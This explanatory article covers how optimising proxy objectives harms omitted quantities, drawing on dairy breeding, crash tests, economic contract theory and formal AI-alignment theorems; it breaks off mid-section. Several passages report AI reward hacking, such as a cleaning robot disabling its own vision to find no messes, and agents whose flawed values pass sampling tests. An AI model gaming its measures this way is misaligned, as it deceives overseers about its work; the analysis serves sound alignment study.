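# How optimising some objectives damages the quantities left out

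## Optimising some of what matters and leaving out the rest

Between 1964 and 2004, breeders of Holstein dairy cattle in the United States selected mainly for milk, and annual yield rose by 79 per cent, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms. Fertility fell over the same period, and by 2004 cows took about 30 days longer to conceive. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) describes a control herd at the University of Minnesota that was managed in the same way as a selected herd but was not selected. Its milk yield and fertility did not change.

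Breeders made cows less fertile without meaning to. The American system for rating breeding animals had no fertility score until 2003, and breeders selected for the traits that were scored. The same thing can happen whenever people optimise a few measurable quantities in place of everything they care about, whether they are designing a wing, ranking videos for a website or training an AI system. How much, if at all, the omitted quantity suffers depends on how it is related to the measured ones.

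### The basic terms

An *optimiser* is any procedure that searches through options for the one that scores best, such as an algorithm, a breeding programme or a team of engineers working towards a test. The function that produces the score is the *objective*. A *constraint* is a condition that an option must meet whatever its score, such as a limit on weight or cost. Designers usually build objectives and constraints from *indicators*, which are measured numbers that each summarise one aspect of how good a design or behaviour is, such as litres of milk, drag or the share of users who click.

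Many optimisers move in small steps and use the *gradient* to choose each step. The gradient of an objective f(x₁, …, xₙ) is the list of its partial derivatives (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂xₙ). Each derivative is the rate at which f rises as one of the variables the optimiser can change increases, and together they give the direction in which f rises fastest. The gradient contains no information about anything outside f, so if two steps raise f by the same amount and one of them ruins something f leaves out, the optimiser is as likely to take that step as the other.

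With several indicators there is often no single best option, because a lighter part costs more or a cheaper one breaks sooner. An option belongs to the *Pareto front* if every option that beats it on one indicator does worse on at least one other. Engineers often compute the whole front and leave the final choice to a person. This helps with trade-offs among the chosen indicators but not with anything else, because the front has axes only for those indicators. Two designs can share a point on a front for weight and cost but differ in how easy they are to repair. A design that is easy to repair but slightly heavier than another design at the same cost is left off the front, so the person choosing never sees it.

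Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does. The *reward* is the number the system receives for each action in each situation. The *policy* is the system's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time, so the policy corresponds to the design and the reward function to the objective. Where nobody can write a suitable reward by hand, developers collect human judgements, such as which of two answers is better, train a *reward model* to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward.

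Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that either kind of reward is often only a stand-in for what the designer intends. Their example is a self-driving car, whose reward would have to capture arrival time, passenger comfort, compliance with traffic laws and more. Many of these are hard to measure, and someone has to decide how to weigh them against each other.

*True utility* is the value of an outcome when everything that matters is counted. The term is useful even if nobody can write true utility down. A *proxy objective* is the function that the optimiser works on instead. An *omitted quantity* is something the designer cares about that the proxy leaves out, and a *side effect* is a change in an omitted quantity caused by optimising the proxy. For the Holstein breeders, the proxy objective was a score based mostly on milk, fertility was an omitted quantity,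 and the extra 30 days were a side effect.

### Why omitted variables go to extremes

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine*, on the online forum Edge, that a system optimising over n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable, and Russell compared it with King Midas getting exactly what he asked for. The philosopher Sven Neth quotes the passage in *Against Proxy Optimization* as the intuition behind his own argument. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the same situation formally.

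Omitted variables reach extreme values because they are indirectly connected to the objective, whereas a variable with no connection would end up wherever chance put it. Lowering a connected variable frees a little material, time or room for manoeuvre, which raises the objective slightly. Because the objective doesn't include the loss, the optimiser can keep making the same trade until the variable reaches a physical limit, even if each gain is very small. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) warns that an agent might cause major disruption around it for even a tiny advantage on its task.

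Russell's wording also allows for cases without harm. He wrote "often", and he limited the claim to *unconstrained* variables. A bound can keep a variable from reaching an extreme value even when the objective leaves it out. An extreme value matters only if somebody cares about the variable.

### Three kinds of proxy

Neth classifies proxies by how they differ from true utility. A *subset proxy* depends on only some of the quantities that matter. If true utility is a function of n features of the world, the proxy is a function of k of them, with k smaller than n. For example, a reward for the self-driving car that counted arrival time but ignored comfort and traffic law would be a subset proxy.

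A proxy may instead include every quantity that matters but combine them by too simple a formula. In Neth's example, true utility is αx + βy, but nobody knows the weights α and β, so the designer uses x + y. This formula gives x and y the wrong relative weights, and an optimiser will produce too much of whichever one it overvalues.

A proxy can also contain nothing the designer cares about and merely correlate with the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues study such a proxy in a traffic simulator, where a small number of autonomous cars help to regulate the flow among human drivers. The goal is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. They call a proxy reward correlated if it has a correlation r > 0 with the true reward over the situations and actions that some base policy produces, here a model of ordinary human driving. The base policy matters because the correlation describes how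 people usually drive, and a policy trained to maximise speed may drive quite differently. In this simulator and three other realistic settings, they found that the correlation broke down under optimisation and that the true reward ended below what the base policy had achieved.

The kinds overlap. A speed reward leaves out commute time, so one can also treat it as a proxy that omits the only thing that matters. Neth notes that the basic theorem about subset proxies covers this case.

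From here on, the main subject is subset proxies. They are common because some things, such as a person's steps, are much easier to measure than others, such as their health. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) makes the same observation about online platforms, where clicks and watch time are easy to record but often leave out wellbeing and work against it.

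### Three routes to damage

An omitted quantity can lose out because it competes with the measured one for a shared resource. Neth imagines a university department that maximises its publication count as a proxy for research success. At first the two rise together. But the department has limited time, and eventually writing another paper takes hours that would have made the existing ones original or significant. Staff end up flooding journals with variations of the same paper, so the count keeps rising while research success declines. A department that could measure significance perfectly would face the same trade-off, but it would stop giving up significance for more papers sooner.

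Damage can also occur without such competition, because nothing in the objective keeps the omitted quantity from changing. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and saves effort by knocking over a vase of water in its path. Suppose instead that a second path is just as quick and avoids the vase. Both paths earn the same reward, so whether the vase survives is a matter of chance. The designer could add a penalty for breaking it, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets, walls and many other things in the room, and it may not be feasible to list them all.

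Amodei and colleagues argue that a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. This is a reason to expect drift to do harm on average. The argument depends on that premise, so it is much stronger for a furnished office than for a place that was in a poor state to begin with. They also grant that side effects everyone likes don't need to be prevented.

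The remaining way to cause this damage is to measure the indicator under only some conditions. An optimiser can then improve its scores under the conditions its designer tests while making performance worse under conditions between or beyond them. Car crash tests give an example. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that rates cars, had for some years run a test in which the front left corner of a car, on the driver's side, strikes a barrier. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crashes at 40 miles per hour for seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver-side test. One would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side, and the other six ranged from acceptable to poor.

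Airfoils optimised for a few flight conditions can, in much the same way, lose *off-design performance*, the engineers' term for performance in conditions that the optimiser did not sample. The crash results cover only seven vehicles of one class, and they do not establish that the passenger's side had become weaker than in older cars. It may simply not have received the improvements made to the driver's side.

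Real cases do not always fit a single mechanism. Ma and colleagues found 198 genes with fertility functions in or near the stretches of the Holstein genome that selection had altered. In those stretches, genetic variants that favour milk yield were more strongly associated with lower pregnancy rates than across the genome as a whole. They conclude that selection for milk also spread variants that harm fertility, a process geneticists call hitchhiking. Because the two traits were inherited together, breeders who selected for one also changed the other. This differs from drift, since the change had a steady direction, and it is not quite a contest over a budget either.

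### Omission and gaming

In all of these cases the measured number was correct. The cows did give more milk, and the department did publish more papers. In *gaming*, by contrast, someone or something falsifies the number or tricks the instrument that produces it. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes and might disable its own vision so that it finds none. Outside AI, Hendrycks and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which made cars designed to bypass emissions monitors.

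The crash tests show how to distinguish gaming a measure from leaving something out of it. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), drivers of vehicles rated good in the driver-side test were 12 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. If carmakers had gamed the test, a good rating would have made little difference in real crashes. The rating reflected real protection for the driver, so the weakness on the passenger side was an omission rather than a sign of gaming.

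The distinction matters because the two problems call for different checks. Measuring exhaust on the open road can reveal that a car runs cleanly only in the laboratory. Finding a weak passenger's side required a new measurement, because repeating the driver-side crash test more carefully would never have revealed it.

Published usage is looser than this. Amodei and colleagues distinguish "negative side effects" from "reward hacking", whereas Laidlaw and colleagues use "reward hacking" for any case where optimising a correlated proxy leaves true reward lower than under the base policy, which covers both. Hendrycks and colleagues class academics who chase bibliometric scores at the expense of research impact as gaming a proxy, but they class platforms that maximised clicks and ended up addicting many users as an example of unintended consequences. The department with near-identical papers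 falls under omission here because its count is accurate, though a reader of those papers might call it gaming.

### The order of work

Guarding against omission involves five steps: listing what matters, choosing indicators, optimising, checking the omitted quantities, and repairing what has gone wrong. The list comes before the choice of indicators because a designer who starts from the available data tends to list only what the data contain. Checking requires a *baseline*, which is the design, model or state that the optimised result is compared with. Without the unselected herd in Minnesota as a baseline, poorer feed or housing would have remained a possible explanation for the fall in fertility.

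Dairy breeders took these steps slowly and out of order. The American evaluation began with milk and fat, added protein in 1977 and body type in 1978, and added fertility a quarter of a century later. Early breeding indices in most dairy countries also favoured angular cows. *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* explains that angularity is the opposite of the good body condition that supports fertility. Selecting for it therefore probably contributed directly to the decline in fertility. Scandinavian breeders had added fertility and health to their index decades earlier. Between 1985 and 2005, several measures of fertility stayed roughly constant in the Norwegian Red breed while fertility fell globally, but a comparison between breeds and countries cannot isolate the effect of the index. Holsteins provide further evidence. Denmark, Finland and Sweden have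 included fertility traits in selection since 1994, and *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population* reports a rising genetic trend in the fertility index of Holstein bulls there.

IIHS addressed a gap in its crash testing by adding a passenger-side test, on which 10 of 13 midsize cars earned good ratings, according to The Day's *Passenger side protection added to IIHS safety qualifications*. These cars were larger than the SUVs of 2016, so comparing the two results does not measure the improvement exactly. The tests still left out the back seat, where carmakers had seldom added the airbags and advanced seat belts they put in the front. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* reports that in cars of the 2007 model year or later, belted people in the back seat are 46 per cent more likely to suffer a fatal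 injury than belted people in the front. The institute has since put a second dummy behind the driver.

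## When optimising a subset does harm

Economists studied partial measures as a problem of pay long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure and reward part of an employee's work. One of their examples is a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that the tests covered and give up the rest, such as curiosity, creative thinking and skill in writing and speaking.

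### Paying for one task out of two

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between two tasks. The employer has a noisy measure of the first task and none of the second, and pays a wage that rises by α for each unit of measured output. The worker chooses the efforts that maximise pay minus the personal cost of working.

What happens to the second task depends on how effort on one task changes the cost of effort on the other. If an extra hour of test preparation makes an hour of discussion more tiring to provide, the tasks are *substitutes*, and a higher α draws effort out of the unmeasured task. When the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate of pay for the employer and worker together is

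α = (v₁ − v₂ · c₁₂/c₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(c₁₁ − c₁₂²/c₂₂)).

Here v₁ and v₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. The terms c₁₁ and c₂₂ are how fast effort on each task becomes more costly as the worker does more of it, and c₁₂ is how fast effort on one task becomes more costly as the worker does more of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and the noise in the measure is σ².

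The ratio c₁₂/c₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort the employer loses for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose the measure is perfect, so that σ² is zero, and each extra hour of test preparation takes half an hour from discussion. If the two are equally valuable, the best bonus is half of what the test preparation is worth. If discussion is twice as valuable, the best bonus is zero, so measuring test preparation more accurately does not solve the problem.

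If c₁₂ is instead negative, work on one task makes the other easier, so a bonus for the measured task increases effort on both, and the employer should pay a larger bonus than if the tasks were unrelated. Leaving a task out of the pay formula therefore does harm only when that task competes with the one in the formula.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a more extreme case. A homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful. The job is worthless without some care, and the contractor minds only the total effort, not how it is split between punctuality and care. With any bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor puts all the effort into punctuality, which makes the job worthless. With a fixed fee, the contractor has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to follow the homeowner's instructions, so a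 fixed fee is best. This result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom defend the assumption by arguing that workers may enjoy their work up to some limit.

They find that fast-food contracts are consistent with the model. Franchise owners kept at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay. A manager on commission would have reason to neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that someone else owns. The pattern is evidence about how firms write contracts but does not measure what happens to neglected tasks.

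Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same reasoning to AI systems. They assume that a system spreads a limited budget of effort over N qualities of its output, of which its developers evaluate only K. The system acts as if each quality's weight were (1 − λ)wᵢ, plus a bonus if the quality is evaluated, where wᵢ is the quality's true weight and λ is the degree to which evaluation drives the system's behaviour. Unevaluated qualities therefore have the lowest weights relative to their true importance. Each of them gets at most its ideal share of effort, because if one got more than that, every other quality would too, and the total would exceed the budget.

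Wang and Huang compare the system with an ideal allocation, not with an earlier state, so an unevaluated quality can receive less effort than it should and still improve, for instance because a newer system has a larger budget. They also argue that distortion grows without limit as AI systems gain tools, because the number of qualities rises faster than developers can evaluate them. Their formulas don't establish this, because lower coverage doesn't always mean more distortion. If developers evaluated nothing, every weight would shrink by the same factor (1 − λ), so the proportions would be right and the system would allocate its effort ideally.

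### A model with a resource constraint

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask when optimising a subset proxy makes things worse than at the start. In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, s₁ to s_L, one for each attribute that people care about. True utility U(s) rises with every attribute, and so does R(s), a function that measures resource use. A state is feasible only if R(s) is at most zero, so people cannot have as much of every attribute as they want. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

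The subset proxy rises with each of the J attributes it includes. An optimiser starts from some initial state and moves continuously through feasible states until the proxy reaches its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the optimiser's route.

Their Theorem 1 is that if the optimiser settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. The proof is by contradiction:

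1. Suppose that the optimiser has settled and some omitted attribute is still above its floor.
2. Lower that attribute slightly. The proxy does not change, because it does not depend on the attribute.
3. Resource use falls, because R rises and falls with every attribute. A little of the resource is now free.
4. Spend it on a small increase in one of the measured attributes. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score.
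5. The earlier state was therefore not the best one for the proxy, so the optimiser could not have settled there.

This makes Russell's remark about extreme values precise. It applies to every proxy that measures only some of the attributes and increases with those it measures, however carefully a designer has weighted them.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. A reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, wrote that the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work" and that a casual reader might think the results more general than they are. The step fails when an omitted attribute uses none of the shared resource or supports the measured attributes. For example, a delivery firm that counts only parcels delivered on time still has a reason to maintain its vans, because it needs them to make deliveries.

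Theorem 1 also does not determine whether the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that it may even be the best state available, if the omitted attributes matter so little that none of the resource should go to them.

### How far utility can fall

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u is *compact*. A set of points in ordinary space is compact if it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Under this condition, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually run out of resources or bring utility below u. The condition ignores the floors, so it has to hold even if attributes can fall without limit.

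If the condition holds, then for any subset proxy, any omitted attribute and any utility level u, however low, there is a depth such that utility ends at or below u if the attribute's floor lies below that depth. If the condition fails, this guarantee does not hold for at least one proxy and one route.

The argument is close to the proof of Theorem 1. Among the feasible states with utility of at least u, compactness ensures that one has the highest proxy score. If the floor is low enough, the optimiser can lower the omitted attribute a little further from there and use the freed resource to increase a measured one, which raises the proxy score. The new state scores higher than every feasible state with utility of at least u, so its own utility must be below u. An optimiser that pursues the highest possible score therefore eventually brings utility below u permanently.

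When the condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the true utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. They prove that the condition holds if three things are true: each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero, without ever rising, as the attribute grows; utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute; and the resource needed per unit increase in any attribute never gets close to zero. The optimiser then keeps moving resources to where they add less and less true utility.

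### Four attributes of a recommender system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. The model represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen by requiring that A² + B² + C² + D² be at most 100. Well-being is again the hardest to measure, and the designers optimise A + B.

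All four values need to stay at zero or above. Below zero, a value's square grows as the value falls, so a lower value would use more of the resource.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine that the system begins with a chronological or random ranking, which gives high diversity and well-being. Let the starting state be (A, B, C, D) = (1, 1, 7, 7). This and the other starting states below are illustrative. Suppose the optimiser raises A and B equally, lowers C and D equally and always uses the whole resource.

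| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy A + B | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.40, 6.40) | 6 | 18.81 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 19.48 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises utility. Increasing A and B slightly from the starting state lowers C and D by only a seventh as much, because the attributes are squared, so a small cut to a large one allows a larger increase in a small one. The exchange rate reaches one for one at (5, 5, 5, 5), the best feasible state. Over-optimisation begins after that, and utility falls. At (7, 7, 1, 1), utility is back at its starting value, and increasing A and B slightly more lowers C and D by seven times as much. The optimiser continues because the proxy can still rise by 1 per cent, from 14 to 14.14, and this lowers utility by a further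 1.86.

Choosing a different pair of attributes would not change the final utility, because all four enter the formulas in the same way, but including more attributes would raise it. If the proxy is the sum of J attributes, the optimiser divides the whole resource equally among them and utility ends at 10√J, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.14 for two, 17.32 for three and 20 for all four. With three attributes in the proxy, utility would rise in the system that started at 16, although the omitted attribute would still fall to zero.

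The outcome also depends on where the system starts. At (3, 3, 3, 3) utility is 12 and the squares sum to only 36, so much of the resource is idle. Optimising the same proxy leads to the same final state, where utility is 14.14, higher than at the start. An optimiser that used up the idle resource before taking anything from C and D would raise utility to 18.81, at (6.40, 6.40, 3, 3), and then lose most of the gain. So a designer can optimise past the peak and still end up with a better system than the original.

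Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that this example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but it does so only loosely. Negative values also use up the resource, so an optimiser of A + B would leave C and D at zero even if they had no floors, and utility would never end below 14.14. The example shows utility rising and then falling, but not the unlimited loss that Theorem 2 describes.

### Neth's objections

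Neth accepts Theorem 1 but doubts that compactness identifies the cases in which proxies fail. He uses an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither feature can go below zero, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best feasible state has both features at about 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. Because beauty is hard to measure, the proxy is x alone. Maximising the proxy brings x up to 4.25 and y down to 0, so utility is 4.25.

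Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 from a start of (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 from a start of (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, since the constraint and the utility function are the same. Theorem 2 guarantees harm only if the floor of an omitted feature is low enough, so applying it requires knowing how low the omitted features can go. Here a floor of zero prevents harm for anyone who starts at (2, 2). Lowering the floor for beauty to −1 would reverse that result, with happiness ending at 4.29 and utility at 3.29, below the initial 4. With a floor of −10, utility would end at about −5.7, and happiness would be less than a tenth of a point above the 4.25 it reaches with a floor of zero.

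Neth also objects that compactness rules out reasonable utility functions. Suppose utility never falls below some value. If u is set at that value, every state has utility of at least u, so the collection in Theorem 2 includes every state that satisfies the resource constraint. The states in this collection extend downwards without limit, so it is not compact. Yet a lower limit on utility need not prevent a bad proxy from doing harm. Neth applies an S-shaped function to the utility x + y, which keeps its values between 0 and 1. The ranking of states is unchanged and the proxy still leads to the same corner, but the collection is no longer compact.

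This is a strong objection to compactness as a general explanation of proxy failure, but it does not refute Theorem 2. The theorem concerns unlimited losses, which are impossible by definition when utility has a lower limit.

He also gives a harmless case, in which the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Each unit of the resource does twice as much good in y as in x, whatever the state. Putting all of it into y therefore maximises both true utility and the proxy, even though the omitted feature, x, falls to its minimum, as Theorem 1 requires.

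### Two conditions based on balance

Neth proposes conditions that refer to the floors directly. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. By Theorem 1, an optimiser of the proxy ends with all omitted features at their floors, so under Minimal Balance it cannot end in a best state. The harmless case above fails this condition because its best state has x at the floor. The two-feature example and the recommender system satisfy it.

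Minimal Balance guarantees only that the result falls short of the best. It holds at (2, 2), where optimising the proxy brings a small improvement. *Actual Balance* is a stronger condition that compares the result with the starting state. It requires that some omitted feature starts above its floor, and that letting it fall to the floor would make things worse than they were at the start, whatever happened to the other features. Optimising the proxy drives that feature to its floor, so the result is worse than the starting state. In Neth's university department, Actual Balance holds if papers of no significance would leave research worse off than it is today, no matter how many the department published.

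Actual Balance and Minimal Balance also require less information about utility than compactness does. Rescaling utility can destroy compactness even when the order of states stays the same. Actual Balance depends only on that order, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best, so a designer who can rank outcomes but cannot put numbers on them can still ask whether either condition holds.

Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary, as the recommender system shows. With one attribute at zero, utility can reach 17.32 if the resource is divided equally among the other three. A starting state meets Actual Balance if its utility is higher than that and an omitted attribute is above zero. The state (4, 4, 5.83, 5.83) meets it, with a utility of 19.66. The state (1, 1, 7, 7) does not, because its utility is only 16, less than a system could get by giving up well-being entirely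 and having 5.77 of each of the other attributes. Yet optimisation lowers utility to 14.14 from both starting states.

The condition misses the second case because it is based on the loss of one omitted feature at a time, but the optimiser removes all of them. One could instead compare the starting state with the best state in which every omitted feature is at its floor. For the recommender system, that best state has a utility of 14.14, and the comparison gives the right answer for all three starting states.

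Neth measures the damage in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the utility of the best feasible state minus the utility of the state that maximises the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is the utility of the starting state minus the utility of the state that maximises the proxy, so it is negative when maximising the proxy raises utility.

| Example and starting state | Utility at start | Utility at end | Ideal loss | Actual loss | Actual Balance |
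|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender, (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 | 14.14 | 5.86 | 1.86 | No |
| Recommender, (4, 4, 5.83, 5.83) | 19.66 | 14.14 | 5.86 | 5.52 | Yes |
| Recommender, (3, 3, 3, 3) | 12 | 14.14 | 5.86 | −2.14 | No |
| Two features, (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 | Yes |
| Two features, (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −0.25 | No |

Ideal loss helps a designer decide how much to spend on measurement. If finding and maximising true utility would cost less than the ideal loss, doing so is better than using the proxy. A designer can use actual loss to judge whether doing nothing would have been better. Actual loss is larger when the starting state is better, so a proxy that improves a neglected system can damage one that already works well.

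### What the long run leaves open

All of these results describe where optimisation ends, but not how long it takes to get there. Neth notes that a claim about speed would need stronger assumptions about how the optimiser moves. On the path in the first table, utility peaks when the proxy reaches 71 per cent of its maximum, and falls below its starting level only after the proxy passes 99 per cent. An optimiser that stopped at 95 per cent would therefore have increased utility overall. In the two-feature example, an optimiser that starts at (3, 3) and wastes nothing brings utility below its starting level once happiness passes 94 per cent of its maximum. These percentages depend on the particular formulas, so we can infer little from them about any real system.

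A different route could do harm at once. The model allows an optimiser to reduce diversity and well-being to zero before raising revenue and engagement, which would take the recommender system through a state with a utility of 2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule out this kind of waste when they show that a well-chosen subset can raise true utility near the starting state, but their guarantee covers only small movements.

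Real optimisers also stop at some point, because the budget runs out or the product ships, so the theorems do not show that any particular system has passed its peak. They give a reason to expect a peak, and they imply that a rising proxy score will not show when the system has passed it.

### Other results on unlimited optimisation

Strong optimisation can also end badly for reasons other than omission. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study agents whose values are close to human values but not identical. They model an optimiser as something that shifts probability towards the states it values most, and does so more fully as its power grows. They call an agent's values catastrophic if, as its power grows without limit, the expected value to humans falls to the lowest possible level, whichever optimiser the agent uses.

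One theorem by Cross and colleagues concerns proxies that rise with every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. They show that some proxy of this kind leads to a utility of η or lower exactly when some point on the Pareto front has a utility that low. In their example, a restaurant's agent optimises a proxy that rises with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Such a proxy can still be highest where the agent has sacrificed satisfaction completely.

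In the recommender system, a proxy that includes all four attributes but weights them badly can do worse than one that leaves out two of them. Giving revenue a hundred times the weight of each of the others leads to a utility of about 10.3, while leaving out diversity and well-being and weighting the other two correctly leads to 14.14.

Cross and colleagues also consider agents whose values match human values in almost every state. In a world with finitely many states, none of which people regard as perfect, a single wrong value can be enough to make an agent catastrophic. They imagine an agent that controls two railway switches and agrees with people about three of the four settings but gives the highest value to the one that causes a crash. If people regard some states as perfect, a catastrophic agent has to be wrong about all of those and at least one more. In a continuous world, catastrophic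 values can pass any test for agreement that samples from a continuous distribution and tolerates some disagreement, however little. An example is human values with a very thin spike added at the worst state, which random sampling will almost never find.

These theorems establish that a harmful proxy exists, whereas Theorem 1 applies to every subset proxy in its model. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their spike is not a natural function and that they have not shown how likely training is to produce anything like it. Someone choosing a proxy has more reason to worry about a result that covers all proxies of a common type than about one that needs a specially built example. Theorem 1's drawback is that it assumes everything competes for the same resource.

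A statistical approach, which needs no such competition, treats the proxy score M as the sum of the true goal G and a discrepancy ξ. It represents stronger optimisation as selecting only cases where M exceeds a higher threshold. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large values occur. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful.

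Their analysis assumes that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. If the goal and the discrepancy jointly follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and the goal varies more, selecting for a higher score keeps raising the goal. With a goal variance of 4, a discrepancy variance of 1 and no correlation between them, the goal makes up about four fifths of a very high score. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the goal keeps improving even as the correlation between score and goal among the selected cases shrinks towards zero. A weak correlation among top scorers therefore does not prove that optimisation has become harmful.

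In Majka and El-Mhamdi's harmful example, the discrepancy has a heavy tail, so enormous values are fairly common, and its largest values tend to occur where the goal is smallest. Selecting for very high scores then mostly selects for large discrepancies, and the expected goal falls towards zero, its minimum. Under their formula, for one setting of the tail, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter. Surprisingly, a somewhat lighter tail makes the fall faster, because of how the example ties the discrepancy to the goal. In practice nobody observes the goal or the discrepancy directly, and they call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications.

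## Listing what matters and testing whether one indicator can stand for another

Designers can use Neth's balance conditions to detect problems only with omitted features they have already thought of. The work therefore begins with a list of everything that matters, including things nobody yet knows how to measure. When designers ask people what they want, the answers are usually far from complete.

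### How much people leave off their own lists

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested whether people can list their own objectives for a decision that matters to them. An objective is anything a person hopes to achieve through the decision. In three studies, business students first wrote down every objective that seemed relevant. They then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and matched those to the objectives they had already written down. A ticked objective without a match was one the student cared about but had not thought of.

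Two of the studies concerned the participants' earlier choice of a business school. The other concerned the choice of a summer internship, and its participants were still looking for one. They had a week to think, received a reminder partway through, and could consult other people.

| Decision and participants | Objectives ticked (average) | Written down unaided | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business school, 62 full-time students | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
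| Business school, 70 executive students | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Internship, 28 students | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

On these averages, the share missed is slightly more than half in every study, although Bond and colleagues summarise it as nearly half. The internship students did no better than the others despite their extra time.

The students often missed objectives that mattered to them. The executive students picked their ten most important objectives and ranked them about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had written themselves. Thirty-five per cent had not written down the objective they ranked first, and 79 per cent had missed at least one of their top five. The internship students rated importance from 1 to 9, giving an average of 7.4 to the objectives they had written and 6.8 to those they had missed.

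A ready-made list might lead people to tick things they do not really care about. To check for this, the researchers added an objective that no internship student had mentioned, the chance to mentor other employees. Its average rating was only 2.9, so participants probably did not rate items indiscriminately, though the master list may still have created some preferences as well as revealing them. The matching probably erred in the opposite direction, because participants were generous to themselves. One counted a multicultural group of co-workers as a match for opportunities to meet senior managers, which made the original list look more complete than it was.

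Bond and colleagues also report a business case in which Keeney, starting in 1995, helped Seagate Software, a company assembled from about a dozen acquired firms, to work out its objectives. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked them about customers, shareholders and society, and sent each a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36 per cent, and only one had named more than half. The executives agreed as a group that the combined list represented what the company wanted. Group agreement is weaker evidence than having each person tick items privately, so the 36 per cent is not strictly comparable with the students' results.

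Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions. A student who forgot to list location might still notice on a visit that the school is in the wrong city. An optimiser cannot correct an omission this way, because it works only with the objectives and constraints it is given.

### What makes a list longer

In a later paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney looked for the causes of these gaps. When students had just listed their objectives for buying a poster, the researchers asked them why they had missed so many. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, about half said they had concentrated too narrowly on a few aspects, and 36 per cent said they had not thought hard enough.

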